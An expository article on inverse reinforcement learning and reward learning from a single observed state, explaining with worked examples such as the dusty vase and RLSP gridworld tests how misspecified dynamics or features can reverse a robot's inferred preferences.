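# How Wrong Dynamics and Poor Features Reverse Inferred Preferences

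## How a learner infers what a person wants

Suppose a household robot can tell dusty vases from clean ones, but its model of the world doesn't include dust settling by itself. When it finds a dusty vase in Alice's home, it infers that Alice wants the vase to be dusty.

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program infers a person's preferences from evidence such as their actions, their ratings or the way they left a room. Engineers use it because people find it hard to write down all their preferences. In an example from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to add that it should not break the vases on the way. The program never observes a preference directly, so it has to infer it from behaviour, and a wrong assumption can lead it to infer the opposite of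 what the person wants.

### States, rewards and features

Most work on the subject describes the world as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice. A state *s* is a full description of the situation at one step, and an action *a* is something the person can do in it. The dynamics give the probability T(s′ | s, a) that the world moves to state s′ after action *a* in state *s*. They cover both the effects of the action and changes that happen by themselves. A policy π describes how a person behaves by giving the probability of each action in each state. A reward function *r* gives each state, or each event, a number for how much the person wants it.

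Rewards arrive over time, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much the later ones count. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 three steps ahead is worth 7.29 now. The return of a course of events is the sum of its discounted rewards. Some models don't discount rewards and instead assume that the person plans for a fixed number of steps, called the planning horizon.

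A learner could in principle consider every possible assignment of numbers to states, but there are far too many. Shah and colleagues, like many others, therefore describe each state by a short list of measured properties, the features f(s), and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(s) = θ · f(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + …

Suppose a kitchen is described by two features, the number of dirty plates and the number of broken glasses, and a person's weights θ on them are −1 and −20. Four dirty plates and no broken glasses give a reward of −4, while clean plates and one broken glass give −20, so this person would rather leave the plates dirty than break a glass while washing up. To learn what the person wants, the learner estimates the two weights, and it gets a preference backwards if it gives a weight the wrong sign. Anything without a feature cannot affect the reward, so this learner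 has to treat a broken heirloom goblet and a broken jam jar alike.

### Inverting a behavioural model

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour and the dynamics, whereas ordinary planning computes a policy from a reward function and the dynamics. IRL also needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's rewards lead to their actions. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three most common ones. In the first, the person always acts optimally. The second is Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more likely but mistakes occur. The third is maximal causal entropy, which is related to Boltzmann rationality. In this model, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness in their actions.

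The Boltzmann formula is

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions *b*. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action *a* now and acting optimally afterwards, and β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. Suppose someone can walk to work, with Q = 2, or take the bus, with Q = 1. With β = 1 the probability of walking is e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / 10.11, or about 0.73. With β = 3 it rises to 0.95, and with β = 0 the person might as well toss a coin.

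The learner runs this calculation in reverse. If it sees the person walk on 73 mornings out of 100, it takes the log odds, ln(73/27) ≈ 1, and concludes that β times the difference between the two Q values is about 1. It cannot separate β from the difference, because a difference of 1 with β = 1 fits exactly as well as a difference of 2 with β = 0.5. Each Q value also sums all the rewards the person expects to follow from an action, so the learner needs the dynamics to work out which future rewards could have produced the difference.

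Many reward functions are consistent with even a complete record of behaviour. If every state has reward zero, every policy is optimal, so a learner that assumes optimal behaviour can never rule this reward function out. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change any choice. Potential shaping also leaves choices unchanged. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from *s* to *s′*, where Φ is any function of the state. Along any path, these additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting point.

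A further ambiguity depends on the dynamics. Suppose a button turns a lamp red or blue with equal probability. One person values red at 10 and blue at 0, another has the opposite tastes, and both expect 5 from pressing the button. They press it equally often, so a learner cannot tell them apart however long it watches. If the button instead gave red nine times in ten, a press would be worth 9 to the first person and 1 to the second. This kind of ambiguity is harmless while the learner stays in the environment it learned from, but Skalse and Abate proved that no standard behavioural model guarantees a reward function that still leads to the right policies once the dynamics change. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise note that demonstrations from a single environment mix information about the reward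 with the structure of that environment, and that the inferred rewards often fail elsewhere.

### What the learner has to assume

A learner can interpret a person's behaviour only after someone has supplied the dynamics, the features, a behavioural model, the options the person had and a planning horizon. A mistake in any of these can distort the result. For example, if a student cares about an essay but writes it on the last possible night, a learner that assumes steady planning will infer that the student hardly wanted it written. Similarly, a learner that doesn't know the coffee machine is broken will mistake a customer who orders tea for a tea lover.

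*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats many kinds of feedback as a choice from a set of options, which need not be actions. For a robot that arrives in a furnished home, the options are all the states in which the occupants could have left it, so an untrodden carpet is evidence that people avoided walking on it. The inference also depends on the planning horizon. When Shah and colleagues gave their learner too short a horizon, it became unsure what the person wanted, because one or two actions can serve many goals. Too long a horizon made the person seem indifferent to things they had worked for, because they could have achieved much more in that time.

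Errors in some of these assumptions matter less than errors in others. Skalse and Abate showed that a learner with unlimited data and the Boltzmann model still finds a reward function with the right optimal policies as long as the person takes the best actions more often than the rest, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. In the same analysis, no such guarantee holds for any of the standard models when the learner assumes the wrong dynamics or discount rate.

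That result concerns exact agreement and leaves open how bad a small error can be. In a sequel, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate found that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Simulations in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) gave more reassuring results. The simulated people underestimated how often their moves would go astray, or cared too little about the future, and wherever these faults changed their behaviour only slightly, the error in the inferred reward was also small. The two findings are compatible because the first describes the worst case, while the second comes from a few test environments.

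### Three models of the dynamics

So far "the dynamics" has sounded like one thing. In fact there are three versions that can disagree: how the world really changes, how the learner believes it changes and how the person believes it changes. The probability that a learner assigns to a history of states and actions, given the weights θ, shows where each belongs:

P(history | θ) = p(s₀) × Π T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × π(aₜ | sₜ, θ)

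The factors T describe what followed each action, so they should be the real world's dynamics. The policy π describes what the person chose, and people choose based on what they expect to happen, so the dynamics used to compute π should be the ones the person believes in. Standard methods use the learner's single model for both.

If the learner's model is wrong and the person's is right, the learner attributes outcomes to the wrong causes. A learner that does not know that grass grows will assume that the owner of an overgrown lawn made it that way. It will also overlook the work of keeping a lawn short, since in its model short grass stays short by itself. This error is most direct when the learner sees only the final state and has to infer the history, as the algorithm Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) does. A learner that sees every state and action is less prone to this error,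 because the factors T are then the same for all values of θ and cancel when it compares them. The wrong model still distorts what the learner thinks the person expected.

If a person has a false belief, and the learner knows the truth and assumes the person does too, the learner infers a preference the person doesn't have. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) point out in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* that actions which look poor in the real world may be close to optimal under the person's beliefs about it. For example, people tend to underestimate inertia, so they skid on icy roads without wanting to.

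*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of people who avoid a safe shortcut because they think it is dangerous. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, a fall into a hole has a reward of −100, and the shortcut runs past a hole and saves four steps. Someone who believes the edge is slippery, with a one in three chance of a fall, will nearly always take the detour, say 98 times in 100. The learner correctly models the ground as firm, so with β = 1 and a reward of −1 per step, it would predict the detour only about 2 times in 100. If the number of steps is the only feature that differs between the routes, the learner has to explain odds of 98 to 2 by the four extra steps, which gives a reward of ln(49) / 4, or about +0.97, per step. The true value is −1, so the learner concludes that the person enjoys the extra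 walking about as much as they actually dislike it. With a feature for closeness to holes, the learner could have inferred a dislike of edges instead, which is also false but does less damage.

Shaheen and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect people's feedback. They asked 211 participants to help a character called Elfie plan routes to a cookie. They randomly told some that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery, but kept the goal the same for everyone. Participants in the slippery group gave feedback closer to the routes that suit slippery ground, whether they compared two routes, corrected one or placed obstacles to force a new plan. Their own ratings of how likely a slip was partly explained the effect. The trial shows that beliefs about the dynamics affect feedback, but not how large the resulting error in inferred rewards would be, because the instructions were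 blunt and the researchers did not fit reward functions to the feedback.

A person's mistaken belief can also lead the learner to infer a goal the person does not have. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. The person therefore prefers to see the robot go left. A learner that scores each move by how much it actually helps, and assumes that the person does the same, infers a large reward at the left edge, where there is nothing the person wants.

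The person and the learner may also share a mistake. If both wrongly believe that a bridge has closed, the person takes the long way round, and the learner, which sees each step, correctly infers that the person is in a hurry. But a robot that acts on this inference and the same false belief will make the same needless detour.

### Noisy, uninformative and inverted inference

These errors affect the answer differently. A noisy inference varies around the truth, and more data corrects it. The walker with a 0.73 chance of walking each day has about a 3 per cent chance of taking the bus on most of ten mornings, which would mislead a learner that saw only those mornings. Over a hundred mornings, the chance of mostly taking the bus is negligible. An uninformative inference barely changes the learner's beliefs, because the evidence would look much the same whatever the person wanted. Shah and colleagues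 note that in the home with the purple door, Alice's feelings about carpets make little difference to the final state, so that state reveals little about those feelings.

An inverted inference has the opposite sign or ordering from the person's real preference, and more data makes the learner surer of it. If the walker who fears the edge takes the detour 980 times in 1,000, the estimate stays at +0.97 per step and its margin of error shrinks. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) illustrates the same distinction between biased and merely noisy ratings with a robot vacuum cleaner that cannot grip hardwood floors. An owner who does not know this will keep giving it low ratings for skipping the hardwood living room, even when it has done everything it can. In the paper's experiments with such false beliefs, the learned preferences could be the complete opposite of the true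 ones.

Errors in the inferred reward cause harm when a robot acts on it. With a noisy estimate, the robot usually does roughly the right thing. If a feature's weight is near zero, the robot ignores that feature, so it may break a vase in its way but won't seek out vases to break. If every weight's sign is flipped, the learned reward is −*r*, and the policy with the highest return under −*r* has the lowest return under the true reward *r*. The robot therefore seeks the worst available outcome, and a more capable robot finds a worse one. STARC distance, which measures how far apart two reward functions are, is at its maximum of 1 between *r* and −*r*.

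A learned reward with a single wrong sign can lead to the worst possible policy. Van Roy (2025), in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, describes a world with three states in a cycle: a common state with reward 0, an unpleasant intermediate state with reward −1, and a goal with a large reward, say 20. If leaving the common state takes about 100 steps on average, the best policy goes round the cycle and collects 19 every 102 steps or so, about 0.19 per step. A learner might get every reward right except the intermediate state's, which it infers to be +1, perhaps because it saw people heading there on the way to the goal. Under the learned reward, the full cycle averages about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state gives 1. A robot that maximizes the learned reward therefore stays there permanently, at a true reward of −1 per step, which is the lowest any policy in this world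 can average.

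## The dusty vase: a background process left out of the model

The idea behind RLSP is that a home already reflects what its occupants want before anyone gives a robot an instruction. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) gives the example of a clean floor. If the occupants had wanted it dirty, they would have made it dirty, and if they did not care, someone would have walked across it in dirty shoes by now. The only explanation left is that they want it clean.

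This inference relies on effort as evidence. A floor stays clean only if people work at it, and people who do not care about floors seldom do. Shah shows in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* that such inference is particularly good at finding what a robot should leave unchanged, which people tend to forget to mention. He also names a drawback, a "status quo bias", in which the inferred reward strongly favours the state as the robot found it, so the robot usually needs other information before it changes anything.

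To recognise effort, a learner has to know what would have happened without any. It gets this from its model of the dynamics.

### How RLSP works

RLSP estimates the reward weights θ, taking as given the observed state s₀, the dynamics, the features and the number of steps *h* for which Alice has been acting. It also requires her starting state, or a probability for each possible starting state.

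RLSP starts with some reward weights, checks how well they explain the observed state, and adjusts them step by step. A more direct method would simulate Alice's behavior under every possible reward function and keep the ones under which she might well have left the house as it is, but there are far too many to try.

It first works out how Alice would act if the current weights were her real ones. It assumes maximal causal entropy and calculates backwards from the last step:

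Q(s, a) = θ · f(s) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a)

The first sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the second over the actions a. The probability of action a in state s is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

Next comes the probability of the observed state. Nobody recorded what Alice did, so RLSP adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that end in s₀:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(s₋ₕ) × Π T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × π(aₜ | sₜ, θ)

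The sum runs over pasts and the product over the steps within each past. With five actions and twenty steps, Alice could have followed about 95 trillion sequences. RLSP uses dynamic programming to avoid listing them. It moves forward one step at a time and stores, for each state, the probability that Alice has reached it and a running total for the gradient.

The gradient is the direction in which to change the weights so that s₀ becomes more probable. Shah and colleagues derive it as a weighted average over pasts:

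∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past | s₀, θ) × ∇ ln P(past | θ)

For a single past,

∇ ln P(past | θ) = Σₜ [ f(sₜ) + E F(s′ₜ₊₁) − F(sₜ) ].

Here F(s) is the total of each feature that the learner expects from state *s* to the end if Alice acts on the current weights, and E averages over the states her action could have led to. The bracket is therefore the feature total expected after Alice chooses her action minus the total expected before. If her actions in the likely pasts produced more clean floors than the learner expects under the current weights, the weight on clean floors goes up. RLSP adds a term for a Gaussian prior, which pulls all weights towards zero, and repeats the procedure until the weights settle.

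*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler version of the gradient for a successor algorithm, Deep RLSP. The program simulates backwards from the observed state to find what Alice must have done. It then simulates forwards from the start of those pasts to find what she would do with the current weights, and subtracts the forward feature totals from the backward ones. Suppose the vase is intact and the current weights reward broken vases. The backward simulations contain an intact vase and the forward ones a broken vase, so the weight on broken vases falls.

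In this calculation, the dynamics T determine both what Alice could expect from each action, through Q and F, and which pasts could have produced the observed state and how probable each one is. The factors T cancel for a learner that sees every action, but they do not cancel in RLSP, because each past in the sum has its own product of them. If T lacks a background process, every past in which that process produced the observed state gets probability zero, and the learner divides its belief among pasts in which Alice produced it herself.

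### Dust that settles by itself

Rohin Shah used the dusty vase in 2019 to illustrate this failure, in which the learner takes settled dust for something that Alice wanted.

The inference is harmless when the learner's model has the right dynamics. Shah and Krasheninnikov explain that a vase becomes dusty without any effort from Alice, so it will end up dusty under most reward functions she might have. The learner then has no reason to put a particular value on dusty or clean vases.

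We can quantify the difference with an invented example. Alice bought ten clean vases, and three are now dusty. Let θ be the reward of a dusty vase minus that of a clean one, so a negative θ means she dislikes dust. The effort of changing a vase's condition reduces her reward by *c* = 2, and she chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.

If dust settles by itself, a vase that Alice leaves alone becomes dusty, which is worth θ to her. Keeping it clean is worth −*c*. The probability that it ends up dusty is

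P(dusty) = exp(θ) / (exp(θ) + exp(−c)) = σ(θ + c),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns log odds into a probability. The observed share is 0.3, with log odds of ln(3/7) ≈ −0.85. So θ + 2 = −0.85, and θ ≈ −2.85. Alice dislikes dust a good deal, since she has kept seven vases clean at some trouble to herself.

Now suppose the learner believes that a vase stays clean unless Alice makes it dusty. In its model, leaving a vase alone is worth 0 and making it dusty is worth θ − *c*, so P(dusty) = σ(θ − *c*). With the same three dusty vases, θ − 2 = −0.85, so θ ≈ +1.15. The learner concludes that Alice likes dust enough to put it on three of her vases despite the effort.

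RLSP has no separate term for effort, because its rewards depend only on states, but chores have a similar effect there. With an effort of 2, someone who does not care about the result leaves the job undone with odds of e² ≈ 7.4 to 1. In RLSP, a person who does not care about anything acts at random, and is similarly unlikely to happen to take the particular actions a chore requires.

If *L* is the log odds of the observed share, the right model gives *L* − *c* and the wrong one gives *L* + *c*, so the two estimates always differ by 2*c*. They have opposite signs exactly when *c* is greater than the absolute value of *L*. With *c* = 2, this happens for every share between about 12 and 88 per cent, which includes two to eight dusty vases out of ten.

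| Dusty vases out of ten | θ if dust settles by itself | θ if only Alice can make a vase dusty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.20 | −0.20 |
| 2 | −3.39 | +0.61 |
| 3 | −2.85 | +1.15 |
| 5 | −2.00 | +2.00 |
| 8 | −0.61 | +3.39 |
| 9 | +0.20 | +4.20 |

The limits of 12 and 88 per cent are the shares of dusty vases that the wrong and right models, respectively, predict if Alice does not care about dust (θ = 0). The inferred sign of θ depends on whether the observed share is above or below this baseline, so the wrong model reverses the sign whenever the observed share lies between the two predictions, as Alice's 30 per cent does. The gradient at θ = 0 shows the same reversal. Under the right model, the 3 dusty vases observed are 5.8 fewer than the 8.8 expected, which lowers θ, while under the wrong model they are 1.8 more than the 1.2 expected, which raises it.

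The learner cannot detect its mistake from the data, because both models fit equally well. Under each model, some θ predicts a dusty share of exactly 0.3, and at that θ the probability of three dusty vases out of ten is about 0.27. More vases make the learner more confident in the wrong estimate. With ten, the standard error of θ is about 0.69, which leaves some doubt about the sign. With a thousand vases, 300 of them dusty, the wrong estimate is still +1.15, but its standard error is 0.07. A prior helps only a little. With a standard normal prior on θ and ten vases, the most probable θ is +0.76 under the wrong model and −2.00 under the right one.

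A robot acting on the right estimate would clean the three dusty vases, which is worth about 8.5 to Alice. A robot acting on the wrong estimate would leave them dusty and, if it could spread dust easily, would also make the other seven dusty, leaving her worse off by about 20. The status quo bias does not protect the seven clean vases because the reward is linear in the number of dusty vases, so a positive weight gives ten dusty vases a higher reward than the three the robot found.

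### A single vase

Shah's own example has only one vase. Without a prior, neither model gives a finite estimate of θ, because σ(θ + 2) and σ(θ − 2) both increase with θ without reaching a maximum. With a standard normal prior, the most probable θ after seeing one dusty vase is about +0.77 under the wrong model and about +0.11 under the right one.

Even the right model therefore does not lead us to infer that Alice dislikes dust. The estimate of θ barely changes, and it shifts slightly in the wrong direction, because a dusty vase is poor evidence when vases get dusty anyway. An Alice with θ = +1 would leave the vase dusty with probability 0.95, and an Alice with θ = −1 would do so with probability 0.73, so the observation favours the dust lover by only 1.3 to 1. Under the wrong model, which leaves out the fact that vases get dusty on their own, the two probabilities are 0.27 and 0.05, so the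 same single vase favours the dust lover by 5.7 to 1 and leads to a confident but false conclusion.

With a single clean vase, the pattern reverses. The estimate moves to −0.77 under the right model, in which a clean vase is the result of work, but only to −0.11 under the wrong model, in which vases stay clean by themselves. This is why the seven clean vases in the larger example did not correct the learner's error. It gave far too much weight to the three dusty ones and hardly any to the evidence of Alice's cleaning.

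### When the error reveals itself

The wrong model produces an inverted inference only if it contains some way for Alice to make a vase dusty. Suppose that in the model the vase starts clean and Alice can only wipe vases or leave them alone. A dusty vase then has probability zero for every θ. Computing the gradient of ln p(s₀ | θ) requires dividing by p(s₀ | θ), which is zero, so the calculation fails and the engineers find out that something is wrong with the model.

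Shah and colleagues saw a similar breakdown when they gave RLSP the wrong number of steps. With a known starting state, the algorithm often found that Alice could not have reached the observed state in that many steps. They therefore ran that test with every starting state equally likely, which avoids the breakdown but also removes the warning that the number of steps is wrong. Their robustness tests varied the starting state and the planning horizon but always gave RLSP the correct dynamics.

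The sign of the estimate also depends on the learner's belief about the starting state. If its prior makes each vase equally likely to have started dusty or clean, and its model lets Alice change either state at cost 2, it predicts that half of an indifferent owner's vases will be dusty. When three in ten are dusty, fewer than predicted, the estimate is −1.69, which has the right sign. When seven in ten are dusty, the estimate is +1.69, although the right model gives −1.15. Uncertainty about the past therefore narrows the range in which the inferred preference is reversed, but doesn't eliminate it.

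Modeling a far-fetched way for Alice to make vases dusty distorts the inferred preference more than modeling an easy one. Suppose the model lets her carry in dust from the attic at an effort of 6. The three dusty vases no longer have probability zero, so the inference doesn't break down, but the learner now has to infer θ ≈ +5.15 to explain why she made that much effort. An engineer who assigns a small probability to every conceivable action to keep the model from crashing can therefore replace a visible error with a larger, hidden one.

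Learners that observe more than one state have a related warning sign. In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) study a learner that tries to match the share of time a demonstrator spends in each state. If the learner's dynamics differ from the demonstrator's, a matching policy may not exist. They give a test that uses the learner's dynamics and the observed shares to determine whether one does. If the test fails, the learner's model is wrong. But a wrong model can also pass, as with Alice's ten vases, where the wrong model fits perfectly.

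### Can the learner find out that dust settles?

Shah did not see the need for correct dynamics as a serious obstacle. He pointed out that dynamics are empirical facts about the world and do not depend on anyone's values, so powerful AI systems should come to understand them well. He was less sure that this is true of features.

The reply is plausible for the fact that dust settles, which a learner could get from a housekeeping manual, but the learner also needs to know how fast it settles. In the example of ten vases, three of them dusty, Alice again cannot put dust on a vase, and every vase she neglects will be dusty by the time the robot arrives. The learner knows about dust but assumes that a neglected vase becomes dusty by then with only probability *d*. Leaving a vase alone is then worth *d*θ, and P(dusty) = d × σ(dθ + c). With *d* = 1/2, the estimate of θ is −3.19, close to the correct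 −2.85. With *d* = 1/3, it is +0.59. The sign changes at about *d* = 0.34, so a learner that knows dust settles can still get the preference backwards if it thinks a neglected vase is about a third as likely to become dusty as it really is.

The learner has to get such rates from something other than the scene it observes. Shah and colleagues acknowledge, as do Shah and Krasheninnikov, that nobody can learn how the world works from a single state. Both suggest that the robot build its model while acting and revise its view of Alice's preferences as the model improves.

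Deep RLSP was a step in this direction. Lindner and colleagues supplied a physics simulator with the correct forward dynamics, including gravity, so they only had to train a backward model, a network that predicts the previous state from the current state and the last action. They report that good enough backward models were still "quite hard to train", and they limited the simulated past to ten steps because the model's errors build up with each step. Ten steps is a short time for dust, which matters only over long periods.

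One of their tasks also shows how training data can leave out a process. The program normally learned its backward model from random movements. When the task was to balance a pole upright, random movements made the pole fall so quickly that the model never learned what a balanced pole looks like. Lindner and colleagues had to add data from a controller that could already balance it. A household robot trained in a showroom where staff dust every morning would have the same kind of gap in its data.

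They also tried a method that ignores the past and rewards states whose features resemble those of the observed state. When a simulated two-legged "cheetah" had to run backwards, this method scored about 12,400 from a single observed state, compared with 5,700 for Deep RLSP. On the balancing pole, it scored 6 out of a possible 1,000, while Deep RLSP scored 303. So a learner can do without the dynamics when the state alone makes the goal clear. The dusty vase still requires them, because a method that copies the observed state would keep the vase dusty too.

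Recent work with real robots further supports Shah's optimism. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) presents MPAIL2, a method in which a robot arm learns the dynamics from its own movements while it infers a reward from demonstrations. With no prior training and no simulator, the arm learned in under 40 minutes to pick up an object and put it in place with 82 per cent success, compared with 12 per cent for a method that copied the demonstrated actions. The versions of MPAIL2 without a learned dynamics model never succeeded on the real robots.

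These tasks are favourable, though, because they depend on how objects respond when the arm pushes or grips them, and the arm can produce thousands of examples of that itself. Very little dust settles in 40 minutes, and the arm has no incentive to stay still and observe it. Han and colleagues also measured whether the robot completed the task, which it can do even if some weights in its inferred reward have the wrong sign.

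How accurate would a learned model have to be? Viano and colleagues derive a limit on how much return a learner can lose when it observes an expert in a world with different dynamics:

loss ≤ γ R / (1 − γ)² × d(T, T′)

R is the largest absolute reward. The distance d(T, T′) is the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' next-state probabilities, for the state and action where that sum is largest. They also show that the bound is tight, so the loss can be that large in the worst case. They suggest using the formula to decide how good a simulator must be before a learner relies on it. Keeping the loss below a tenth of the largest possible return requires a distance of at most about 0.011 when γ = 0.9, and 0.001 when γ = 0.99.

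Suppose a clean vase has a 1 per cent chance of becoming dusty at each step, and the learner puts the chance at zero. The distance between the two models is only 0.02, but after 100 steps 63 per cent of neglected vases are dusty and the learner expects none. With γ = 0.99, which gives weight to roughly the next 100 steps, the formula allows a loss of 198 times R. The best and worst possible returns are only 200 times R apart, so at that horizon the guarantee rules out almost nothing. A learner that judges its model one step at a time can therefore miss a slow background process.

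Collecting more evidence about preferences does not make up for a poor model of the dynamics. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse a learner that infers rewards from people's comparisons between two courses of events. The learner cannot see the true state, so it estimates it with a learned model. The upper bound on its error has three parts. The first shrinks to zero as people make more comparisons. The second depends on how accurate the learned dynamics are, and more comparisons do not reduce it. The third comes from a technical adjustment that keeps the estimate stable.

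The limit on the second part holds only if earlier states soon stop affecting the current one, so that old errors fade. The condition is (1 − κ)(4 − 3κ′) < 1, where κ is the overlap between the next states that can follow from two different current states, and κ′ is the overlap between the observations that two different states can produce. The vase gathers dust at 1 per cent per step and stays dusty if nobody touches it, so κ is at most 0.01. The condition then requires κ′ to be above 0.996, which means that dusty and clean vases must look almost identical. The theorem gives no guarantee for a learner that can tell them apart, though such a learner may still do well, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

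### Is RLSP more fragile than learning from recorded behaviour?

One alternative to RLSP is to record what many people do over months or years and apply ordinary IRL to the recordings. When asked to compare the two in 2019, Shah said RLSP was much more fragile. He expected slight errors in its dynamics, features or available actions to cause big errors in the inferred reward. He guessed that this was less true of large-scale IRL, though he said both would be bad.

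Recordings do better in the comparison for dust. Suppose a camera shows that Alice wipes a dusty vase about half the time, again at an effort of 2. A wiped vase actually stays clean for 5 days, but the learner's model leaves out the settling of dust and predicts that the vase will stay clean for the remaining 30 days of the recording. Because Alice wipes half the time, the benefit of wiping must equal the effort. The true reward of dust is therefore −2/5 = −0.4 per day, while the learner calculates −2/30, or about −0.07. The learner underestimates Alice's dislike of dust by a factor of six but gets the sign right, because the recording shows her removing the dust and the learner doesn't have to infer where it came from.

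The recording also shows vases becoming dusty with nobody near them, which has probability zero under the learner's model. IRL assumes that every recorded step has a probability above zero, so the data contradict the model. The contradiction goes undetected unless the program checks for it, because standard methods leave the factors T out of the calculation and so never compute the one that is zero.

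Recordings do not protect against every error in the dynamics. A learner can watch every step of the walker who fears a slippery edge and still conclude that they enjoy long detours, because it is wrong about what the walker expected. Skalse and Abate prove a more general result in their 2024 paper. Even if a learner knows exactly how often a person takes each action in every state, and its dynamics are wrong by an arbitrarily small amount, none of the standard behavioural models can guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 from the true reward, so the inferred reward could be almost unrelated to what the person wants. They add that restricting the rewards the learner considers may avoid this. Considering only rewards over a few household features is one such restriction, but it helps only if the person's real preferences fit within it.

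Results are more encouraging outside the worst case. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* proves that the average squared error in the reward weights is at most proportional to the error in the learner's predictions of behaviour, which is at most proportional to the error in the dynamics. The proof assumes, roughly, that if raising a weight has made an action less likely, raising it further does not make the action more likely again. The constant can be very large. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit on the prediction error is 1,000 times the error in the dynamics, so a distance of 0.02 between the models allows a prediction error of 20. That limit is too loose to be useful in practice, although the errors in the paper's simulations were much smaller.

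The ten-vase example is consistent with this result because the learner's error there is large. With Alice's true θ of −2.85, the wrong model predicts that fewer than 1 vase in 100 will be dusty, but 3 in 10 are. The example therefore supports only part of Shah's judgement, namely that a missing background process can reverse an inference from a single state and that recorded actions can prevent the reversal. Whether a slight error is enough to reverse the inference depends on how long the process has been running. An error of 1 percentage point per step hardly matters to a learner that looks back over two or three steps. But RLSP has to account for everything that happened since Alice started, and over a hundred steps the same error makes it explain most of the dust incorrectly.

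## The toy train, the apples and the moving boxes: tests of inference from one state

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five gridworlds, which are grids where Alice, and later a robot, moves one square at a time. RLSP had the correct dynamics in all five, so the tests show how well the inference works with a complete model.

The status quo bias makes an inferred reward hard to test alone, because a robot that follows it usually does nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore also gave the robot an incomplete instruction, such as a reward for reaching the purple door, and added the two together:

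θ_final = θ_Alice + λ θ_spec

Here θ_Alice holds the weights that RLSP inferred, θ_spec holds the instruction, and λ sets how much the instruction counts. λ was tuned for every method, and each method was scored by how much of Alice's true reward the robot collected. An inferred weight with the wrong sign therefore does not lower the score as long as the robot still does the right thing.

The tests compared RLSP with three simpler robots. The first followed only the instruction. The second was penalized for any difference between the current features and those present when it arrived. The third used relative reachability, which penalizes making states harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing.

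### Five gridworlds

The vase room has features for the number of broken vases, standing on a carpet and being at each door. Alice had crossed the room without breaking the vase, so RLSP inferred a negative weight on broken vases. It also inferred a small positive weight on carpets, because most of her possible routes cross them. The robot walked around the vase to the purple door.

The second gridworld adds a toy train that runs along a fixed track and breaks if anyone steps on it. Its features include one for a broken train and one for each train position on the track. RLSP inferred negative weights on broken vases and broken trains, and no weight on any train position. The robot that was penalized for every changed feature broke the train immediately, to stop its position from changing.

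In the apple gridworld, the robot has no instructions. Three trees grow apples, and the features are the number of apples on the trees, the number in the basket, whether the robot is carrying an apple, and the robot's location. The basket was empty when Alice started and holds two apples when the robot arrives. RLSP inferred a positive weight on apples in the basket, a small positive weight on carrying an apple, and a negative weight on apples on trees. The RLSP robot continued harvesting, while the two robots with penalties left the apples alone.

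The train in the battery gridworld stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery. Alice started with two batteries, and one is left. RLSP inferred that she wants the train to run and that she dislikes batteries. In the easy version, the instruction rewards both a running train and the purple door. In the hard version, it rewards only the door, and only RLSP's robot kept the train running.

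RLSP failed in the last gridworld, where the vase is far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal but is in the robot's way. An intact vase is no evidence here that Alice took care to avoid it, so RLSP gave broken vases a weight near zero and its robot walked over the vase.

| Gridworld | Instruction alone | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
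| Vase room | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | succeeds | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Far-away vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

### Background processes inside the model

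Like the dusty vase, the toy train changes without anyone acting, but here the learner's model includes the change. Unless Alice breaks the train, it ends up at the same place on the track whatever she wants. The observed state therefore gives RLSP no evidence for moving the weight on the train's position away from zero.

Suppose instead that the model left out the train's motion but allowed Alice to push the train. RLSP would then have to assume that she had pushed it to its current position, and would infer that she wanted it there. A robot acting on that inference would have the same incentive to keep the train in place as the robot that broke it. Shah and colleagues did not test this version.

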